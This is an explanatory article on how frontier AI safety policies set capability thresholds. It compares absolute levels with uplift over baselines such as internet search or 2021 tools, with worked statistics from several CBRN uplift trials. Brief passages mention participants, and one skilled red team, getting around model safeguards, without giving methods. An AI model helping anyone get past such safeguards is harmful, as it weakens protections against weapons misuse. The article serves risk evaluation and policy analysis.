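# Absolute and Baseline-Relative Capability Thresholds for AI Risk

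## Fixed levels and margins over a baseline: the terms and a numerical example

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards for an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most thresholds concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or serious cyberattacks, or AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. The practice took shape in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Other developers followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists capability thresholds among the elements that twelve company policies share.

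The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the main alternatives to capability thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure, but some small models have harmful capabilities and some large ones do not. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm, as aviation regulators do when they limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but nobody has the historical data needed to set such a limit for AI. Most developers chose capability thresholds because capability is more closely related to harm than computation is, and easier to test than the probability of harm. Capability is still "an imperfect proxy for risk", as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*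 (2024) puts it, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and for what.

The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "if-then" procedure for thresholds. The developer judges whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra protection. If so, the developer adds safeguards, then judges whether the model is fit to release or to train further. A model over the threshold can therefore still reach the public. For example, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights found in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) that an unreleased model helped people plan radiological attacks. The developers added training data aimed at such requests and updated the content filter. When the tests were repeated, the model no longer met the criteria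 for crossing the threshold.

### A fixed ability or an added one

An absolute threshold describes what a model can do, regardless of what people could do without it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such a system meets the threshold even if a library holds the same instructions. To apply the threshold, a tester needs only the model's answers and someone competent to check them.

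A baseline-relative threshold specifies how much a model must add to the baseline, which is what an actor could do without the model. If a layman could find and follow the same instructions in a library, the model may add almost nothing, in which case it stays under the threshold however good its answers are.

The same distinction applies to risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than total risk, since catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on their absolute probability. Uplift is narrower. It is the gain in a person's performance or chance of success from having the model. Calculating marginal risk from uplift also requires knowing how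 many people would try and how much damage a success would do.

Some thresholds combine a fixed level with a margin over a baseline. Amazon's CBRN threshold, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, covers a model that gives "expert-level, interactive instruction", a fixed ability, and thereby provides "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", a margin. Companies variously describe the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that this ambiguity leaves developers to judge for themselves how much is too much.

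The wording also specifies a type of person, most often a novice, meaning someone with at most basic technical training in the field. To recruit novices for the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues accepted people who had passed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science but had not completed a major or minor in the subject. They set no minimum training for the nuclear part. The choice of person affects the result, because a trained biologist starts from a higher chance of success and has less to gain.

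### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose a person attempts some dangerous task. Write p₀ for the chance of success without the model and p₁ for the chance of success with it. There are two common ways to state the uplift:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

The table applies three possible thresholds to three invented tasks. The absolute threshold is 50% success with the model. The two baseline-relative thresholds are a gain of at least 10 percentage points and a doubling of the chance of success.

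| Task | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | 50% success? | Gain of 10 points? | Doubling? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 | no | no | yes |
| B | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 55% | 58% | 3 points | 1.05 | yes | no | no |

Task A crosses only the ratio threshold, because tripling a very small chance leaves it small. Task B crosses only the other two. Task C shows a weakness of fixed levels. People were already above the level before the model arrived, so the fixed level attributes to the model an ability that it hardly changed.

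Which relative measure is better depends on what one wants to know. Over a thousand attempts at each task, the model adds 40 successes to Task A and 200 to Task B. If a success does equal damage in both, the model adds five times as much harm in Task B, the one that the ratio threshold allows. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's first policy by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made an early argument for using the difference. It recommended thresholds based on "absolute risk above a given baseline", not relative risk over it. Despite the word "absolute", this measure is the difference, so it is still relative to a baseline. IAPS presumably preferred it because other industries state their tolerances as a yearly probability of a given number of deaths, which can be compared with an added probability but not with a ratio.

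Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio U = HAI ÷ H, where HAI is the performance of a person with AI and H is the performance of a person alone. They find it easy to grasp, since U = 5 means that people do five times as well with the model. They also like that the ratio has no units, which lets them compare proportional gains between a study that counts correct answers and one that times a procedure. When the person alone has no chance of success, H is zero and U goes to infinity, which they see as a useful flag for a newly created ability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

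An infinite U is a crude flag because U is infinite whether the model raises the chance of success from zero to 0.1% or to 90%. A trial also can't establish that H is zero. If none of 50 people succeeds without the model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Since p₁ cannot exceed 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ p₀, so a success rate that is already above 50% cannot double. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, but no task with a baseline above 20% can reach that ratio.

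In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio alone doesn't determine the accuracy levels, since 4.16 could mean a rise from 2% to about 8% or from 20% to about 83%. The result clearly passes a threshold of twice the baseline, because the whole interval is above 2. It would not settle whether a fivefold threshold was met, because 5 falls inside the interval.

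Small baselines also require larger experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning a study for 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. By the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, this would take about 620 people per group for Task A and about 160 for Task B. A trial of ordinary size is therefore most likely to miss a real effect on the tasks that a ratio bar is best at catching.

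The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND use it for any improvement in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, applied it to improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human.

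### The baselines in use

Both formulas contain p₀, so both depend on what the person without the model may use. Developers and researchers work with several baselines:

- No AI. The comparison group has web search, textbooks and ordinary software, but no language model.
- The tools of a named past year, or a dated baseline. In May 2025 OpenAI's wording referred to 2021 and Anthropic's to 2023.
- The tools available today, or a rolling baseline. It includes whatever exists on the day of the test and so rises as tools improve. Amazon's "publicly available research or tools" has this form.
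- Other AI models. These may be a competitor's model, the company's own earlier model or, in Microsoft's framework, models that anyone can download.
- Human experts. The tester sets the model's performance, or that of a novice using it, beside the performance of trained people on the same task.

A baseline can also be pre-AI, excluding modern AI models, or post-AI, including those already available. The main finding of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of company policies, is that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. Even a date may not make this clear. The review gives 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline, although ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, whereas Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 baseline as access to the models available in 2023. The choice between these readings could easily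 decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

On Task B, a 60% success rate is a gain of 20 points over a group that scores 40%, but only 5 points over a group that has a better search tool and scores 55%. The second gain misses the 10-point threshold, while the 60% rate passes the absolute threshold of 50% in both cases. This stability is the chief advantage of an absolute threshold, and a dated baseline shares much of it. With a rolling or post-AI baseline, total risk can climb while each new model adds little, a pattern that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares to slowly boiling a frog.

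Human experts are an unusual baseline because their scores don't show what a novice could do without the model. "Better than an expert" works much like an absolute threshold set at a human level, as long as expert performance doesn't change. It may change, since experts use AI too, and many thresholds that mention human performance don't specify whether the human has AI assistance. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the experts had only the internet, and novices with a model beat them on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

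### The wording of a threshold and the test that decides it

Researchers can test directly whether a model crosses a baseline-relative threshold by running an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with a control group who have only the baseline tools. They assign participants to the groups at random and give everyone the same tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the AI does the tasks alone, to show whether people contributed anything beyond passing on the model's answers.

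Large trials of this kind take months to plan, run and analyse, and new models appear much faster than that. It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that control participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. Any such use raises p₀ and makes the model look less helpful than it is.

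For these reasons developers often use an absolute score to judge whether a model meets a relative threshold. They give the model a set of test questions, with no human participants, and infer from a high score that it would help a novice. Two steps of this inference are doubtful. First, a person with the model may do worse than the model alone, as Zhang and colleagues often observed, because novices did not make full use of it. Second, knowledge may not carry over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, concluded that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps at the bench. Both errors make false alarms more likely, and a false alarm is the less serious mistake when the potential harm is a mass-casualty weapon.

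Gupta and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the same model. More than 500 novices wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios. One group had only internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

For the margin, the researchers required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the range of some measure. On a likelihood scale from 0 to 100%, this equals the 10-point margin in the table above. The improvement had to appear both in plans written from scratch with the model and in plans revised with it. For the fixed level, specialists rated the instruction in the plans made with the model, and the model met the threshold if at least 10% of the ratings were "expert-level" or higher.

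The model passed the fixed level in all four weapons domains, with expert-level shares of 69% for chemical, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological. It passed the margin only in the radiological domain. Amazon's wording requires both, so under it three of the four alarms from the expert-level test would have been false. None of the participants carried out a plan, so even the margin rests on specialists' estimates of what would have worked.

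Both verdicts depend on the numbers chosen for the thresholds. The researchers picked the 10% share after discussion with specialists, and if they had picked 30%, the biological and nuclear domains would have dropped out. For the margin, they also used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when a study makes many of them. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on it in safety work because, they argue, it can hide real risks, and they recommend also reporting the uncorrected results.

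## Comparison with internet search: OpenAI's GPT-4 trial of 2024

Most early uplift trials on biological weapons used internet search as their baseline. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the largest, which tested GPT-4 with 100 people. RAND, an American research institute, published a smaller study with the same baseline in the same month. Newer models have long surpassed the 2023 models that both teams tested, so neither result applies to AI in use today. The methods are still worth studying because later trials used the same baseline and had the same problems.

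### Who took part and what OpenAI measured

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people at student level who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly split the experts into two groups of 25 and did the same with the students. In each pair, one group could use the internet and their existing knowledge, while the other could also use GPT-4.

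Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different agent, so no participant learned a whole process. Participants worked alone for up to five hours, and half of them finished within about three hours.

For security reasons, OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students got the ordinary version with its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, against about 1% of the experts', and some students spent much of their time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended. The trial therefore did not measure how much an unrestricted model helps a novice, the person most thresholds name. OpenAI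 tested this a few months later. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse.

OpenAI measured the accuracy, completeness and innovation of each answer, the time each task took, and how difficult the participant found it. Specialists who did not know which group an answer came from scored the first three from 1 to 10. The accuracy score followed the order of the steps, so a person who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

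### Three verdicts on the same scores

With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 made no clear difference to the time taken or the difficulty people reported.

OpenAI analysed the accuracy scores in three ways:

| Analysis | Result with GPT-4 | Statistically significant? |
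| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on each task, corrected for multiple tests | Higher on almost all tasks | No |
| Total accuracy, one test without correction | Higher | Yes |
| Number of people scoring at least 8 out of 10 on each task | Higher on almost all tasks | No |

The second analysis appears only in a footnote. OpenAI concluded overall that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

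The score of 8 resembles an absolute threshold. OpenAI called it a threshold for increased concern because it reasoned that scores close to 10 were worrying, even though only a 10 meant success at a stage. It then compared how many people in each group reached 8, which made the analysis relative to the internet again. If 8 had been a true absolute threshold, one person with GPT-4 reaching it would have been enough to raise an alarm.

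The psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that on one of the five tasks, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8 or higher, against 1 of the 25 without it. That gain of 12 percentage points and ratio of 4 would cross both relative thresholds in the invented example above, the 10-point gain and the doubling. But the counts are so small that chance could explain the difference. If GPT-4 had no effect and the same five experts would have scored 8 or higher anyway, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly −4 to +28 points, so the data are consistent with GPT-4 being anything from useless to very dangerous.

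### Why a gain can matter without being significant

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one like it, by convention less than 5% of the time. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures, in five tasks, for both experts and students, which makes 50 tests. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of these would pass at the 5% level on average. The Bonferroni correction reduces such false positives by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. If it covered all 50, a difference counted as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.1% of the time.

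With 25 people in a group, very few real effects are that large. OpenAI's summary reports the average gains without a margin of error, but we can estimate one roughly. If we assume that scores on a task have a standard deviation of 2 points, meaning that most people fall within 2 points of the average, a measured gain of 0.88 on that task would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +2.0.

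If GPT-4 really does add 0.88 points, a single uncorrected test would detect the gain a little less than half the time, and the corrected test would detect it in about one trial in twenty. For the corrected test to detect it 80% of the time, OpenAI would have needed about 160 people in each group. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could reveal only very large effects. The gain in total accuracy was statistically significant partly because that test was not corrected, and partly because adding up a person's five scores evens out some of the luck in each.

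Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. In his view, it suits researchers who try many comparisons with no hypothesis in mind, and OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He is right that the single test on total accuracy answers that question best. Two of his other arguments are weaker. He observed that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if one group happened to contain better biologists, it could have come out ahead on all five. He also picked out the task with the 4-to-1 result after seeing the data, which the correction is meant to discourage. He concluded that non-experts are less of a worry, but the students had the restricted model.

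OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance. Standard methods guard mainly against false positives, but in a safety test a false negative may do far more harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims that AI causes some effect. That makes sense for a claim that AI helps office workers, but in a test against a weapons threshold it would make missed dangers more likely unless the trial were also larger. The paper also recommends reporting the size of the effect with a confidence interval, which suits both purposes.

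Statistical significance also depends on how many people take part, as Walsh noted, but the danger does not. With the same assumed spread of scores, the students' gain of 0.25 on a ten-point scale would probably become significant in a trial with 800 people per group, though the gain would be no larger. To decide whether a gain matters, someone has to say what size would be worrying, and OpenAI reported that it did not know. Anthropic later specified uplift ratios in advance for its trial of Claude Opus 4.

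Gupta and colleagues set their margin at 10% of a measure's range, which is 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts in OpenAI's trial gained an average of 0.88 points across five tasks, just short of that margin, so their gain on at least one task probably passed 0.9. By that standard, GPT-4 would have stayed under the threshold mainly because the trial was too small to make the gain statistically significant.

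### RAND's red-team study

For RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three to play attackers and write a plan, an exercise known as red-teaming. They wrote four fictional scenarios and gave each one to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member, so a full team could spend 240 hours on one plan. By comparison, OpenAI's participants spent 20 to 30 minutes on each task.

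Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their differences before settling the final scores. The researchers then combined the biological and operational scores using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which gives a lower result than a simple average when a plan is strong on one side and weak on the other.

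| Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models together (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. None of the p-values is near the usual cutoff of 0.05, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not assist with planning a biological attack. No plan scored in the "satisfactory" part of the scale, so a fixed threshold at that level would have led to the same conclusion.

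The trial was very small, with only twelve teams. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of the models, and 0.8 is a tenth of the scale's range. The study could therefore barely rule out a gain as large as the one Gupta and colleagues later treated as material. Each scenario had only one internet-only team, so a single unusual team could also distort the comparison. In the fourth scenario, both models seemed to help, but the internet-only team had spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise.

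A team's makeup affected its score more than access to a model did. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and they got the lowest and third-lowest scores in the study, 1.25 and 2.12. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, got the highest score, 5.24. However, fewer judges scored its plan, and they did so without the joint discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The team's chat logs showed that the biology in its plan came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature.

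Two differences between the studies could explain why OpenAI saw a small gain and RAND saw none. OpenAI's experts had a model that did not refuse, while one of RAND's models refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to search engines. RAND's long schedule may also have given the internet-only teams time to find what they could have got sooner from a model. One RAND team said its model "just saves time". But OpenAI found no time saving, so this second explanation is uncertain.

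Both companies and critics at times drew too much comfort from such results. Walsh quotes RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor, which goes well beyond what a study of written plans can show. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Zhang and colleagues used much the same baseline but got a very different result, with novices about four times as accurate using newer models as using the internet alone.

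### Is internet search the right baseline?

The main argument for using internet search as the baseline is that an attacker already has it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the RAND and OpenAI trials with a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues, in which three groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't tell how far the students would have got with a search engine. A tester who looked only at the chatbots' answers would have raised an alarm over the RAND trial too, but Mouton and colleagues found that most of the troubling answers in that trial repeated information that was easy to find online.

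A common baseline also makes trials easier to compare. Meta used internet-only control teams when it tested its Llama 3 models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports no significant uplift. But the agreement among the early trials is weaker evidence than it looks. Peppin and colleagues found that the same firm, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies they compared, including RAND's and OpenAI's.

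A common objection is that writing a plan for a biological weapon does not show that someone could make one. OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. Because biological attacks are nevertheless rare, they inferred that laboratory access and practical skill limit attackers more than information does. The objection is a fair criticism of the trial's tasks but not of its internet-only baseline, which researchers can also use in laboratory studies. In a small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), participants did bench work with either ChatGPT and the internet or the internet alone, and one more person finished in the ChatGPT group. A much larger laboratory trial followed in 2026.

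A more serious problem with the baseline is that "the internet" means different things in different trials. RAND barred its teams from the dark web, printed sources and anything not in English. A real attacker can use all of these, so RAND's baseline was, if anything, too weak. OpenAI told its control groups that using any generative AI, including Google's AI search feature and the chatbot Bard, would disqualify them. About half of the students used language models every day outside the trial, so for them the trial compared GPT-4 with a more limited search than they would have done at home.

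Control participants may also break such a ban, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this among the threats to a trial's validity. Researchers can instead let the control group use AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that did this, comparing the help a novice got from a model called Beam with the help available from Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial was too small to give a significant result, and comparing two models cannot show what either adds to a search engine. A threshold worded as a comparison with "the internet" allows either kind of control group, so it does not settle whether the baseline is pre-AI or post-AI.

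## Comparison with the tools of a past year: OpenAI's 2021 baseline

A company can settle what "the internet" includes by naming a year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Assistance is counterfactual if it lets novices do more than they could with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

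This baseline predates ChatGPT, so it excludes today's chatbots. Earlier language models such as GPT-3 existed in 2021, but OpenAI probably did not mean to include them. OpenAI also uses 2021 in deciding which risks to track. One condition is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021") and no frontier AI. There, 2021 clearly means the world before frontier AI.

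Anthropic chose a later baseline year, 2023, which it added to its policy in October 2024 and kept in the May 2025 version. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets the CBRN-3 threshold at a model that can "significantly assist" people with a basic science or engineering background in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
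| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Online resources of 2023 |
| Person | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with a basic STEM background |
| Weapons | Known biological and chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Time and money | Not specified | Funding and up to one year |

"Unlimited access" to tools could include subscription journals and specialised software, which is more than most people have online. Anthropic's attacker, however, has a year to work, far longer than participants had in the RAND and OpenAI trials. Someone could learn a great deal in a year from the websites of 2023, so if a model mainly saves time, a short trial will overstate what it adds under Anthropic's wording.

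Anthropic explains in a footnote that it wants to measure risk "relative to the world in 2023" to understand how much risk the current generations of frontier models create. The footnote does not specify whether the baseline includes the chatbots of 2023. If GPT-4 counts as one of the current generations, including it in the baseline would hide part of the risk that Anthropic wants to measure.

OpenAI defines its higher "Critical" level without a baseline year. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, given access to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. The second criterion is an absolute threshold. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, but at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

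### Why fix a year

The main reason for a baseline fixed to a past year, given by the Frontier Model Forum, is to prevent a "shifting goalpost", where models become more dangerous while each one seems to add little to the tools before it.

Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and a 15% chance with the tools of 2023. Companies then release four models one after another, and each is freely available by the time the next arrives.

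| Model | Success with the model | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over 2023 tools | Gain over the tools available just before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% | 8 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 24% | 14 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 30% | 20 points | 15 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 36% | 26 points | 21 points | 6 points |

If the threshold is a gain of 10 points, Model 2 crosses it with OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Model 3 crosses it with Anthropic's 2023 baseline, so the later baseline delays the crossing by one model in this example. No model crosses it with the rolling baseline, although the novice's chance of success has more than tripled since 2021.

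Fixing the year also makes p₀, the chance of success without the model, a constant. If p₀ is 10%, a gain of at least 10 percentage points is equivalent to a success rate of at least 20%. A threshold with a dated baseline therefore works like an absolute threshold whose level depends on a past measurement. The fixed baseline keeps the threshold stable but can also make it outdated.

### When the year becomes too old

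The Forum warns that a fixed year "may be too inflexible to remain robust in the long term", because the risk from the whole range of available tools changes over time. It does not go into detail, but the example above shows how this could happen. Suppose that after Model 4's release, another company releases a small, cheap model that gives a novice a 30% chance of success. The small model would be worse than what everyone already has, yet it would cross the 10-point threshold against both the 2021 and 2023 baselines.

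The gain over 2021 has two parts:

gain over 2021 = (success with the model − success with today's tools) + (success with today's tools − success with 2021 tools)

For the small model this is −6 + 26 = 20 points. The 26 points come entirely from other companies' models, and in reality such gains could also come from better laboratory kits or newly published methods. A dated baseline makes a developer responsible for all of these improvements. The developer would have to add safeguards that sometimes block legitimate biologists, even though an attacker could use Model 4 instead.

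How serious this is depends on what the developer wants to know. Anthropic wanted to know how much risk frontier models create together, and a dated baseline suits that question. The four models together add 21 points to the tools of 2023, though none adds more than 6 to what came before it. A rolling baseline gives a better answer to whether holding back one particular model would make anyone safer. Even then, the answer depends on how well other companies' safeguards work, since a model that reliably refuses to help an attacker shouldn't count as one of the attacker's tools.

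The baseline year determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, but under both companies' rules, competitors' behaviour can affect how strong those safeguards have to be. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic reserved a similar right because its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised in that case to press the US government for regulation.

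### Recreating 2021

A tester who wants to measure uplift over the tools available in 2021 has to simulate a control group from that year.

The simplest way to recreate the 2021 baseline is to ban chatbots and AI search, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 trial. But today's web contains scientific papers published since 2021 and much text written with AI. A stricter tester could give the control group an archived copy of the web from the end of 2021. Archives are hard to search, however, and if participants found less than people could in 2021, the model would look more helpful than it is.

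Neither method can make participants forget what they have learned since 2021. Someone who has spent two years asking chatbots about biology brings that knowledge into the control group. Suppose the true success rate with 2021 tools is 10% and the model raises it to 22%, a gain of 12 points. If the simulated control group scores 13% because of what its members learned from chatbots, the measured gain is 9 points, and the model stays under a 10-point threshold it should have crossed. The measured gain could also be too large, if people who rely on chatbots have become worse at finding information on their own.

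A tester could recruit only people who have never used a chatbot, but such people are increasingly rare. The results may also not apply to likely attackers if the recruits differ from them in age or comfort with computers.

In principle, one good measurement of how novices did with the tools of 2021 could serve for every later model, because those tools will never change. Medical researchers sometimes compare new patients with records of earlier ones in a similar way. But companies wrote their thresholds after 2021, and there seems to be no suitable set of results from that year. The internet-only groups in the early trials by OpenAI and RAND come closest, but they were small and did written tasks. Later trials would also need similar participants and the same tasks, and testers would have to keep those tasks secret for years so that the answers did not end up online or in a model's training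 data.

Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison with 2023 "is hard to make in practice", and describes CBRN-3 as a "conceptual threshold". In another footnote, it says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It therefore keeps a confidential list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. If the list describes what a model can do without reference to other tools, Anthropic was already using something close to an absolute threshold alongside the one defined by comparison with 2023.

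### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for its user. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. Both times it called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. So OpenAI had no experiment showing a clear gain over the tools of 2021.

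OpenAI's procedure does not require such an experiment. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, and OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a danger level. The biological tests cover the same five stages as the GPT-4 trial and include troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI also tests whether a model can use tools directly, for example to order materials online.

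The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by outside experts or a study in a physical laboratory. It judges the evidence as a whole, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations.

An indicative threshold is a fixed score, so the automated tests have no baseline. The year 2021 matters only when someone judges what a score implies about a novice. The link between test scores and the 2021 baseline is weaker still for chemical weapons, because OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for both kinds of weapon.

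This does not make the decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 wrong. A company that waits for proof of uplift may release a dangerous model while the trial is still running. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the same approach to its Astra model's cyberattack abilities, announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic made this approach a rule in its 2025 policy, under which it would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It applied the CBRN-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on that basis.

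An earlier baseline year makes the task harder for a company that has to rule out danger. In the example above, a tester with very precise data could show that Model 2 adds less than 10 points to the tools of 2023, but could not show the same for 2021. In practice, neither company had precise data on either year. The date has therefore served mainly as an instruction to the people judging a model not to excuse it because existing chatbots already give similar help.

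### Dated baselines for AI research

Both companies also set thresholds for models that speed up AI research itself, again by comparison with a past period. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for "AI self-improvement" if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". OpenAI's researchers already had language models in 2024, so this is a post-AI baseline. It is also hard to apply to researchers who joined later, because they have no 2024 record at the company.

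One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to cause an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that such an advance took about 20 weeks in 2024.

Anthropic's highest research threshold in 2025, AI R&D-5, concerned the "effective training compute" of the world's most capable model, a measure that combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. The threshold was a year in which this measure grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average yearly growth by multiplying three factors:

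4.2 (more computation) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements made after training) ≈ 35

Two years at that pace is 35², or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The result depends heavily on the last factor, which was an informal estimate. If the true figure is 2, two years of progress comes to about 550 times, and if it is 4, about 2,200 times.

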